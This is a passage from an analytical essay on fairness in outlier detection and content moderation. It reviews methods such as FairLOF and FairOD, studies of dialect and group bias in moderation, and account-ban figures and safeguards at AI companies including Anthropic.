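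Another of their simulations had 2,000 people in the majority and 400 in the minority, and about 5% of each group were risky. Of the two numbers describing each person, one was a sign of risk, while the other differed between the groups but was unrelated to risk. The detector flagged 2.6% of the majority and 12.8% of the minority, even though it wasn't given anyone's group.

The reason is easier to see in a simpler detector, which measures distance from the average person. Suppose the typical value of some feature is −1 in one group and 1 in another. If the groups are equally large, the average is 0 and the typical member of each group is 1 away from it. If the first group is five times as large, the average moves to about −0.67. The typical majority member is now 0.33 away and the typical minority member is 1.67 away, five times as far, though neither group's typical value has changed.

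A minority's smaller size leads to more flags only if its typical value differs from the majority's on some feature, such as postcode or dialect. Most data contain several such features, and Shekhar and colleagues point out that each one is another basis for flagging minority members as unusual.

The effect of a group's size on how often it is flagged depends on the detector. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of risky members, then deleted up to 80% of one group at random. Isolation forests flagged the shrinking group much more often and wrongly flagged its honest members more often. These detectors split the data repeatedly and flag records that are isolated after few splits, which happens sooner in thinly populated regions. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each record and gives a high score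 to records it reconstructs badly, showed the same bias, but less severely. Training reduces its total error, and a small group contributes little to that total, so the network learns to reconstruct the majority.

The local outlier factor did the reverse, flagging the shrinking group less and making more mistakes about the larger one. Once the honest members of a group are thinly spread, its risky members look no more isolated than their neighbours. A service that switched methods could therefore change which group it overflags.

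In the simulation, a third of the features reveal a person's group, and the two groups are 15 standard deviations apart on those features. Real groups overlap far more, so the size of these effects shouldn't be used as an estimate for real groups.

### Poor features, noise and real differences

A detector can also be unfair because its measure of similarity suits one group better than another. *Fair Outlier Detection* (Deepak P and Abraham, 2020) describes a hypothetical dataset that is 75% male, with a measure that tends to rate people of the same sex as more alike. A woman whose habits are as ordinary as a man's has fewer people of her own sex near her, so some of her nearest neighbours are men, whom the measure places further away. She therefore looks more isolated than he does.

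They also describe the opposite case, in which a health agency might adjust its measure so that men's and women's records mix well, without considering LGBTQ patients. Those patients' records could end up close together, and the local outlier factor would then rarely flag them because each would have many close neighbours. That would spare them suspicion, but it would be a failure if the agency wanted to find patients who need help.

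Ding and colleagues tested a related problem, in which a feature overstates the risk of everyone in one group, as the number of past arrests does if police arrest members of that group more readily. Adding a constant to the group's risk features did not change the detectors' results when other features already separated the groups well. This is only mildly reassuring, because a service that used arrests as a direct measure of risk would still overestimate the group's risk.

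Noise was a bigger problem. When the researchers increased the variance of one group's features, its honest members were more likely to have extreme values. The detectors still worked well if the risky people resembled each other, but if the risky people were scattered, every detector, including one designed to be fair, wrongly flagged more of the noisier group.

Some groups vary more than others even when the data contain no errors. Ding and colleagues mention the "Nymwars" of 2011, when Google, Facebook and other companies tried to block people with uncommon names because they presumed the names were fake. They suggest that such a rule could discriminate against Africans, whose first names vary a great deal. Better measurement would not help, because the names are already correct.

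Groups may also differ in the share of their members who are malicious. Ding and colleagues simulated this by removing some of the risky people from one group while keeping its honest members. Each detector then flagged a larger share of that group than was actually risky, and its precision was lower for that group than for the other.

These causes are harder to identify in real data. Davidson and Ravi (2020), in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, ran five detectors on census records and searched for combinations of education, marital status, family role, race and sex that set the flagged people apart. No combination matched everyone a detector flagged and nobody else. They also ranked the detectors on a looser test, but they defined the score inconsistently, so the ranking is not very informative. In any case, the method can show that flags follow a combination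 of traits, but not whether size, noise, poor features or conduct is responsible.

### Adjusting the neighbourhood

A service can easily correct for a single trait with a few possible values by ranking each group separately and flagging the top 5% of each. This equalizes the groups' *flag rates*, the share of each group flagged, and keeps the order within each group. But it treats two people with the same score differently because of their group, and it stops working when there are many traits. Deepak P and Abraham calculate that nationality and ethnicity alone could produce more than 2,000 combinations. If staff can check only a few hundred people, most of those combinations will have nobody flagged, however extreme their members' scores.

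Their alternative, *FairLOF*, changes the local outlier factor itself. It shortens the distance between a person and her neighbours when many of them belong to other groups, so that she looks less isolated:

adjusted distance = distance × (1 − λ × W × D × V)

V is the share of her neighbours who belong to other groups, and D is her own group's share of all users. W grows with the gap between the largest group's share of the data and its share of the original flags. λ sets the strength of the correction. If the original method flags the largest group disproportionately often, the minus sign becomes a plus.

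Suppose λ is 0.5 and W is 1.1. The distance shrinks by about 9% for someone whose group makes up 20% of users and who has four outsiders among her five nearest neighbours. It shrinks by only 0.6% for someone whose group makes up 1% of users and whose neighbours are all outsiders. Deepak P and Abraham included D to keep the correction from going too far for very small groups, but D leaves the smallest groups with hardly any correction.

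The tests of FairLOF used four datasets: census records, credit card customers, university staff's use of Wikipedia, and students' results in mathematics. Unfairness was measured as the difference between the make-up of the flagged group and that of the whole dataset. When the old and new lists of flagged people overlapped by about 90% (people on both lists divided by people on either), one version of this measure fell by about 30% on average and another by 12%. In the student data, they fell by 17% and under 3%.

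The 90% measures agreement with the uncorrected method, not whether either list was right. Deepak P and Abraham had no labels to check that. *Deep Clustering based Fair Outlier Detection* (Song, Li and Liu, 2021) compared the two versions on seven labelled datasets. It measured the chance that a detector ranks a random target case above a random other one, which would be 50% for guessing. The average across the datasets was about 53% both with and without the correction. FairLOF reduced the difference in accuracy between groups on six of the seven datasets, but on average it was only slightly better than guessing.

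### Penalizing unfairness in training

Shekhar and colleagues' detector, *FairOD*, is an autoencoder that learns to avoid a link between outlier scores and groups. Its training minimizes

α × (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) × |correlation of score with group| + γ × (change in ranking)

where α and γ set the balance between the three aims. The middle term penalizes scores that are systematically higher in one group. On its own, it could be satisfied by a detector that ranked the majority carefully and flagged minority members at random. Shekhar and colleagues call this "laziness". The last term discourages it by keeping the order within each group close to that of an ordinary autoencoder, especially near the top of the list. FairOD needs to know people's groups during training, but afterwards it can score new people without that information.

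The table shows results for three of their datasets. In each, the majority was four times as large as the minority, and 5% of each group were target cases.

| Dataset and target cases | Minority | Flag rates before (majority, minority) | Flag rates after (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high earners | Women | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% |
| Credit cards: people behind on payments | Aged 25 or under | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% |
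| Tweets: abusive posts | African-American dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% |

FairOD nearly removed a large difference in flag rates between groups for the tweets and a small one for the census, but it had almost no effect for the credit card customers. Its penalty reduces the average link between score and group. Since only the top few percent of scores are flagged, a low penalty does not guarantee equal flag rates.

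The correction barely reduced accuracy on these datasets, but the tweet detector was already weak. Both before and after the correction, it ranked a random abusive tweet above a random other tweet only 55% to 57% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance. The correction was still worthwhile because it spared many speakers of the minority dialect from wrongful flags.

In Ding and colleagues' simulations, FairOD handled groups of unequal size well, which is the problem it was built for. But it was vulnerable to noise, and when base rates differed, it had lower precision for the group with fewer risky members.

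### Hiding the group from the detector

Song and colleagues tried to remove information about groups before the detector calculates any scores. One network compresses each person's record into 64 numbers, and a second learns to predict the person's group from them. Through *adversarial training*, the first network simultaneously learns to compress records so that these predictions fail but the records can still be reconstructed. Meanwhile, the system sorts people into ten clusters. A person's outlier score is their distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, divided by the distance from that centre to the cluster's farthest member.

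They tested this on eight datasets against an otherwise identical detector without the second network. On the four datasets they name as their best results for the accuracy gap between groups, adversarial training reduced the gap by 30% on average, although another detector had a smaller gap on one of the four. The average reduction across all eight, calculated from their figures, was about 23%, and the gap grew slightly on one dataset. Average accuracy was about 72% with the training and 70% without it. Much of that difference comes from one dataset, where accuracy rose from 49% to 59%.

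The results behind the eight averages varied widely. The method reached 92% and 95% on two small datasets but only 56% to 59% on four others. The target cases included students with low grades, people with good credit and people who earned more than $50,000 a year, and none was a malicious user. The experiments therefore test whether a detector can find a labelled group of people by looking for unusual records. This often fails because the people in the group aren't unusual.

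Song and colleagues' results also show that a detector can score better on fairness by being less accurate. On an obesity dataset, an ordinary autoencoder ranked cases correctly 72% of the time, with a gap of 18 percentage points between men and women. FairOD cut the gap to about one point, but it ranked cases correctly only 51% of the time, which is close to guessing for both sexes.

### Reweighting several detectors

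A service that already runs several detectors can leave them as they are and change how it combines their scores. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Outlier Ensemble*, took 18 versions of three standard methods and chose weights that minimize

(weighted change from the original combined scores) + α × (squared difference between the groups' average scores)

When α is zero, the corrected scores stay as close as possible to the original ones. Raising α brings the groups' average scores closer together. Changes to high original scores are penalized up to 2.7 times as heavily as changes to low ones, because a service would investigate the people with the highest scores.

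They tested this on eight datasets but had to invent the groups for six of them. Accuracy nearly always fell as unfairness fell. The main exception was a set of breast cancer records, where accuracy rose. Almost any change could have helped there, because one of the original combinations had ranked cases correctly only 77% of the time, compared with 98% for a simple average of the detectors.

A minority group can have the same average score as the majority and still be flagged more often, if most of its members score low and a few score very high. Liu and colleagues also tried a version meant to give people with similar records similar scores, whatever their group. This protects minority members with ordinary records, but it does less for someone with an unusual record, who has few similar people to be compared with.

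### More recent work

Researchers have continued to develop corrected detectors. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies correction to networks, where a detector scores each member partly by their connections. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a fairness penalty to a new detector. In a toy example using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, it treats the risk of reoffending as the anomaly and compares accuracy for people above and below the age of 25.

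*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) examined corrections to ordinary classifiers trained on US census data. One common correction adjusts thresholds to equalize error rates between groups. When it reduced accuracy, the loss was as large for the whole population as for the worst-off subgroup. Tomar calls this "levelling down", and FairOD's result on the obesity data looks similar.

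The evidence so far suggests that a service that knows which group each user belongs to can often bring the groups' flag rates closer together, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Equalizing the rates does not make rarity a better sign of malice. Of the datasets described here, the abusive tweets are the closest to misconduct by users of an online service, and on them the detector barely worked with or without the correction.

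### Which rates should be equal?

Most of these corrections aim at equal flag rates, but a service could aim at equal precision instead, so that a flag means the same thing for everyone. Or it could aim at equal recall, so that malicious users are equally likely to be caught whatever their group. For any group,

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

If two groups have different base rates, a detector that catches any malicious users can make only two of the other three quantities equal for both groups.

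Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, with 100 malicious members in A and 50 in B. The table keeps the flags in group A fixed and shows three ways to treat group B.

| | Users flagged | Malicious users among them | Flag rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 6.7% |
| Group B with equal flag rate and recall | 100 | 20 | 10% | 20% | 40% | 8.4% |
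| Group B with equal precision and recall | 50 | 20 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Group B with equal flag rate and precision | 100 | 40 | 10% | 40% | 80% | 6.3% |

So a service can have equal flag rates and equal precision only if it catches twice as large a share of the malicious users in group B as in group A. That would usually require a detector that works much better on B, or one that the service deliberately makes worse on A.

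Shekhar and colleagues favour equal flag rates, as do Deepak P and Abraham. They appeal to *luck egalitarianism*, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose, such as their race or sex. Being flagged is a burden, so on this view each group should bear it in proportion to its size. Deepak P and Abraham would hold to this even if someone argued that one ethnic group commits more crime. Equal flag rates are also more practical to check than equal precision or recall, because a service can count flags without knowing which users are malicious.

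Ding and colleagues are less committed to equal flag rates. They argue that it could be appropriate to penalize groups at different rates when there is evidence that their base rates differ. The two papers disagree on this even though Akoglu co-wrote both. FairOD, published in 2021, is about who should bear the burden of suspicion, while the later paper also covers the case where one group contains more offenders.

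Evidence that groups offend at different rates can be misleading. Shekhar and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a detector overflags a minority, staff investigate those people, and the offenders they find become training data for the next detector. More investigation finds more offenders, so the minority seems to offend at a higher rate even if it does not. A service that wants to justify unequal flag rates would need evidence that doesn't depend on its own flags, such as checks on a random sample of users.

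Song and colleagues object that a detector can flag two groups at the same rate and still be less accurate for one of them. For example, it might flag 5% of each group but catch 10% of the target cases in one and 5% in the other. They therefore want detectors to be equally accurate for each group, in addition to having equal flag rates.

The false positive rate of her group is what matters most to an honest user. In the table, when both flag rates and recall are equal, the service wrongly flags 8.4% of the honest members of group B and 6.7% of those in group A. This difference nearly disappears when malicious users are rare, because almost everyone in each group is honest. If 0.1% of group A and 0.05% of group B were malicious, and the service flagged 1% of each group and caught 80% of the malicious users in each, the false positive rates would be 0.92% for group A and 0.96% for group B.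 Precision would still be 8% in group A and only 4% in group B. With base rates this low, equal flag rates are a good way to spread wrongful flags evenly, even though a flag is weaker evidence against members of group B.

### Users whose group nobody recorded

All four corrections require data on which group each person belongs to. FairOD, the adversarial method and the reweighted ensemble need it during fitting, and FairLOF needs it whenever it calculates a score. Many platforms have never asked their users about race, religion or disability, and the law may limit what they can collect or infer.

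Having group labels for only some users may be enough. When Tomar hid some of the group labels in the census data, the choice of correction changed less than it did from rerunning the experiment with a different random seed. With no labels, every correction considered became the same as ordinary training.

A service could also estimate people's groups. Shekhar and colleagues did this for the tweets, using a language model to predict the dialect and keeping only tweets for which the predicted probability was above 70%. This filter would often exclude people who mix dialects, so the test provides little information about how a detector treats them.

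*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a way to measure wrongful flags by group without assigning anyone to a single group. Each person counts toward a group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it, and encryption keeps individual data private during the calculation. Suppose the probabilities of belonging to some minority add up to 40 across all users. If the detector wrongly flags two people, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the estimated share of members wrongly flagged is 1.2/40, or 3%. The method still requires someone to find out which flags were wrong. Its estimates can also be misleading if a detector mostly flags minority members who don't resemble the rest of their group, because a model would assign those people low probabilities.

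*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses a tool that needs no demographic data. The tool sorts people into clusters for which the algorithm's results differ, then uses separate data to test whether the differences could be due to chance. This might reveal that a detector more often flags people who share several harmless habits, even if nobody had thought of them as a group. Someone would still have to work out who they are and whether the flags are justified. A person whose preferences resemble nobody else's would not form a cluster, so the tool would miss them.

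Minority viewpoints raise a harder problem than missing data. A service cannot look up how many of its users hold an opinion it has never asked about. Even if it did ask, training a detector to ignore that opinion would remove part of what the outlier score measures, because an unusual opinion may be one of the rare preferences the detector is meant to respond to. Correcting for race or sex makes sense because the detector is not meant to respond to either.

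Ding and colleagues call a detector fair if its flags depend only on features connected with the risk, and not on features that are irrelevant or merely reveal a person's group. In a simulation, the researchers decide which features are connected with the risk. For users of an AI assistant, somebody would first have to find out which preferences, if any, are connected with malice. A service that knew this could look only for those preferences, much as the spearphishing detector scored emails only on features that such attacks have.

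### Small groups inside larger ones

Equal flag rates across the groups a service records can hide differences within those groups. Suppose a service flags 5% of all users and 5% of a religious minority, or 50 of its 1,000 members. If 30 of those 50 belong to a sect of 50 people within the minority, the sect's flag rate is 60%, compared with about 2% for the rest of the minority.

Combinations of traits can cause the same problem. Davidson and Ravi give an example with eight people: two married men, two unmarried men, two married women and two unmarried women. The detector flags both married men and both unmarried women, but nobody else. Checking sex and marital status separately would not reveal this pattern, because the detector flags half of the men, half of the women, half of the married people and half of the unmarried people.

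Ding and colleagues simulated a group that breaks up into many small subgroups. As the group fragmented, the local outlier factor flagged more and more of its members, until it flagged nobody from the other group. Isolation forests did better because some of their cuts used features related to risk. FairOD kept the two groups' flag rates fairly close, but it still had a higher false positive rate and lower precision for the fragmented group.

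They suggest recording narrower groups, since labels such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" cover many distinct populations. That helps only while the groups remain large enough to measure. Twenty yes-or-no traits produce about a million combinations, and most would have few members or none on all but the largest services. Shekhar and colleagues chose not to train FairOD on combined traits because such small groups could make training unstable. If a service flags 1% of its users, the expected number of flags in a subgroup of 20 is 0.2. A single flag would put the subgroup's rate at 5%, which wouldn't be enough to show whether the detector was biased against it.

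## Whom does content moderation wrongly penalize?

Most of the fairness experiments used census, credit or exam records, and nobody lost anything when a detector was wrong. Social media companies remove posts and close accounts every day, and researchers have studied which users are wrongly penalized.

In content moderation, a classifier or human reviewer usually decides whether a post breaks a rule, and the user loses access after enough violations. An outlier score can count against someone who has broken no rule, so moderation records can't show how often a flag for rare preferences would be wrong. They can show how systems treat people whose way of speaking is uncommon in the training data, and how mistakes about posts add up to penalties on accounts. Mistakes are also easier to recognize in moderation, because anyone with the post and the rule can compare them, whereas there is no rule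 to check a rare profile against.

### African American English

The best-known evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. Online workers had labelled the tweets for abuse, about 25,000 in one collection and about 100,000 in the other. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and trained a classifier on each collection.

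The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

The problem was not visible in overall accuracy, because the first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of the others. The 94.3% is consistent with the other AAE figure only if the workers had labeled at least about 88% of the AAE tweets offensive. The collection was also unrepresentative because its creators had started from a list of hate speech terms.

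The workers' labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues asked new workers about 1,351 tweets, the workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they mentioned the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original workers had misread harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the classifier was counted as correct when it made the same mistake, and its real false positive rate was higher than 46.3%.

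Those classifiers were small networks that are now obsolete. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on the language models that platforms use for moderation today, so the current false positive rate for AAE is unknown. Related tests suggest the problem persists.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate speech, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services also missed hate speech that used indirect language. The models with a known date were from 2023, so newer versions may do better.

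Dialect also affects the reward models used to train AI assistants. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that these models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences when the texts were in African American English, and often scored such texts lower. They did not measure moderation, so the result shows only that reward models treat this dialect differently.

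The most recent study, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), tested five openly available systems on hateful messages and similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current guard models, which are language models trained to screen for harmful content. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds of message apart. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

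Researchers have also found that speakers of the language a moderation system handles worst can appear to be treated the most fairly if a study counts only false positives. A system that recognizes very little in a language may flag very little of it. Its speakers then have few posts wrongly removed but get hardly any protection from abuse.

Rarity in the training data may explain some of these errors. In a 2021 test, four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues, who discuss the test, suggest that the systems' training data included plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. An outlier detector could similarly flag an honest user by mistake because their preferences were rare in its training data.

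Some messages cannot be judged by their words alone, however good the training data. Sabadin and colleagues imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", either from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A moderator would need to know who sent it and what else they had said, and knowing that the sender had unusual tastes would not help much.

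### What users say they lost

Moderation on a platform also depends on human reviewers and reports from other users, so tests of classifiers don't show what happens to people there. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 Americans about whether a social media site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. The sample deliberately included many transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives.

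Among transgender participants, 46% had lost content and 19% had lost an account, compared with 26% and 10% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% had lost content and 21% had lost an account, compared with 25% and 10% of moderates. Black participants lost accounts more often than white participants (16% against 10%), but the two groups showed no clear difference in how often they lost content.

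In a second survey, researchers asked 207 people from these three groups, all of whom had lost content or an account, to describe what happened, then compared the descriptions with the sites' rules. The table shows the share of each group that described each kind of removal. Some people belonged to more than one group.

| What the site removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
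|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly false information | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |
| Content removed as adult although it followed the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |

Similar removal rates can have different causes. One conservative participant had posted "I hate LGBT", which broke Facebook's rule against hate speech. A transgender participant said that Tumblr had removed a post about being gay as adult content. This evidence suggests that many of the conservatives' removed posts broke the rules, while transgender participants more often lost posts that the rules allowed.

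The evidence is limited because Haimson and colleagues could not see the removed posts and relied on users' descriptions. The percentages in the table also come from small numbers of people (21% of the transgender group is 14 people). The researchers say they are all politically liberal, which could have affected how they classified borderline posts. They also could not calculate a false positive rate, because they did not know how many harmless posts each person wrote.

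They also cite a press report about a system that acted on accounts directly. In 2019, researchers at Facebook found that proposed rules for Instagram would automatically disable Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. According to the report, managers stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. Disabling accounts is closer to flagging users than most moderation is, but the 50% figure doesn't show how much of the gap came from mistakes.

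### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination, and Meta hired BSR, a consultancy, which published its review in September 2022. BSR had access to Meta's internal data, staff and individual cases.

It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up a larger share of rule-breaking content in Hebrew than in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, a less common dialect, and was trained on the decisions of reviewers who did not always understand that dialect. Palestinians were a statistical minority within the Arabic data,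 much as AAE speakers were in collections of English tweets.

Human error and company policy, not just classifiers, also led to wrongful penalties. A contractor blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa when copying terms from a US government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Many people were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta also banned praise of organizations that the United States designates as terrorist, with no exception for their role in government. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break this rule by talking about their own politics.

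BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff meant to harm either group. It called the bias unintentional, meaning that seemingly neutral policies affected groups differently. The size of the difference is unknown because BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, and it did not publish the enforcement figures because they were not reliable enough.

Meta has since made many of the changes that BSR recommended. Meta (2023) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and tightened control over blocked keywords. In November 2024 it began sending Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented. It dropped a plan to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims.

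The final update says that Meta expects fewer errors in Arabic but gives no error rates. Twelve organizations complained in October 2024, in a letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little hostile speech in Hebrew. They wrote the letter just before the new dialect system started, so it doesn't show how well that system works.

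Each wrongful removal could also leave a strike on the user's account, and BSR found that these strikes remained unless the user appealed. Meta temporarily stopped people from posting on Facebook after two strikes until February 2023, when it raised the threshold to seven.

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1 in 1,000 harmless posts in a common dialect and 2 in 1,000 in a rare one, and that these mistakes are independent. Two honest users, one writing in each dialect, write 1,000 posts each.

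| Strikes needed for a penalty | Chance for the common-dialect user | Chance for the rare-dialect user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 59% | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.45% | 54 |

The higher limit spares nearly everyone in both groups. But if the groups were the same size, most of the few honest users who still reach it would speak the rare dialect. In practice, moderation mistakes also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, such as someone who often uses a reclaimed slur, so more honest users would reach seven strikes than the table shows.

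### When groups behave differently

Unequal penalties can also come from a neutral rule. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They randomly sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the 2020 US presidential election, half of them supporting Trump and half Biden. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

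The researchers also checked which news sites these people had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and so did groups of ordinary people balanced by political party. By either set of ratings, the Trump supporters had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Twitter would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters under a rule against sharing such links, even if it had ignored politics.

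This is a strong argument against treating the suspension gap alone as proof of bias. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove Twitter was neutral. They did not know why Twitter suspended each account, and people who share election hashtags are not typical of either party's supporters.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on Community Notes between January 2023 and June 2024. A note succeeds only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Of the proposed notes, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Of the 19,569 that succeeded, 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. A random sample of posts suggested that Democrats posted more on the platform, so the difference does not appear to result from Republicans posting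 more.

The bridging algorithm suits this question well because its main scale largely separates the two groups that Renault and colleagues compare. Its results are harder to dismiss as the opinion of liberal fact-checkers. The success rates (10.4% of notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% on Democrats') are weaker evidence, because they depend on the quality of both the notes and the posts. Only 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts succeeded, and some of the rest may have been bad notes.

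These findings are hard to use in defence of outlier detection. A rule against misinformation applies to conduct that users can change. A service that flagged more conservatives because their tastes were rare among its users would have to show separately that people with those tastes break the rules more often.

### What would tell bias from conduct

Suppose two services each have 1,000 users in group A and 1,000 in group B. Each suspends 160 people from A and 42 from B.

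| | Rule-breakers | Rule-breakers suspended | Others suspended | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service, group A | 200 | 150 | 10 | 75% | 1.25% |
| First service, group B | 40 | 30 | 12 | 75% | 1.25% |
| Second service, group A | 100 | 90 | 70 | 90% | 7.8% |
| Second service, group B | 100 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0.2% |

The first service treats people who behave alike in the same way, whatever their group. The second is harsh on group A and lenient on group B. Anyone who sees only the number of suspensions can't tell them apart. (Even at the first service, precision is 94% for A and 71% for B, because of the conflict between fairness standards described earlier.)

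Distinguishing them requires a random sample of users from each group, including users the service did not penalize, and a judgement of which users broke the rules. Suspended accounts are not enough, because they exclude the rule-breakers the service missed. Successful appeals are also a poor substitute, because many people never appeal.

The choice of judges also matters. Hiding users' groups from the judges would guard against prejudice, but the experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that judges who aren't told a tweet's dialect call more tweets in African American English offensive. A panel that includes members of each group would help with both problems.

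Researchers without access to a company's records can test its classifier with two versions of the same message. Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company. It scored the toxicity of "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and that of the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", at 95%. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the gap can't come from a difference in conduct. But the test doesn't show how often people on a platform lose posts for this reason.

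Disclosures required by the EU's Digital Services Act provide little evidence of which groups are wrongly penalized. All but the smallest platforms must send their reasons for restricting content to a public database. These records must not include personal data, so they don't show which group a user belonged to, or whether the decision was correct. The largest platforms must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Those figures could reveal poor accuracy in Maltese, for example, but not in Palestinian Arabic or a dialect of English.

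Perfect data on enforcement still would not show whether the rule itself is fair. Meta's ban on praising designated organizations would have restricted Palestinians' political speech more than Israelis' even if Meta had enforced it without error.

### The mistaken bans of 2026

Companies closed many accounts by mistake in 2026. In March, Meta said it would give AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals. One couple lost the accounts they used to teach English to nearly a million followers. The founder of a Juneteenth organization had her accounts taken over by hackers and then closed over alleged child exploitation material.

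Meta says that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts the *New York Times* had asked about. But a 13% reduction could still leave many wrongful bans, depending on how many mistakes the staff made and how many accounts the tools now check. We can't count wrongful bans from the petition, because people can sign without having lost an account, and many who lost one won't have signed.

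Washenko (2026), in *A Bug In Discord's Safety Systems Incorrectly Banned Accounts Since May*, reported in July that a bug may have caused around 8,200 mistaken bans on Discord, a chat platform.

These cases show that account-level mistakes can affect thousands of people before a company corrects them. Neither report breaks the bans down by group, so it is unclear who was hit most. A bug that banned accounts at random would affect each group in proportion to its size, while one triggered by certain words could mainly affect the people who use them. Discord could check for this by comparing the languages of the wrongly banned accounts with those of a random sample of its users.

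## How do AI companies judge the users of their assistants?

AI companies also close accounts in large numbers. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second half.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. A year earlier, about 3% did. Applying the 11% rate to all the bans in 2026 would mean Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts, which is probably too high because someone running a thousand spam accounts has less reason to appeal than an honest user who has lost her work. The total also mixes people who asked for harmful things with people who used Claude from an unsupported country.

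### What the companies look at

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes checks on messages, conversations and accounts. During a conversation, special versions of Claude check for particular kinds of violation. If one of them flags a likely request for spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a few cases it stops Claude from answering. Staff also investigate accounts with repeated violations and may warn the user or close the account.

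Some misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign, is visible only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. A human reviewer can start from the result instead of reading everything.

To find images of child sexual abuse, Anthropic compares uploaded files with databases of known material. These comparisons led to 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it made to the US clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026. A match depends on the file, not on the uploader's identity or other preferences.

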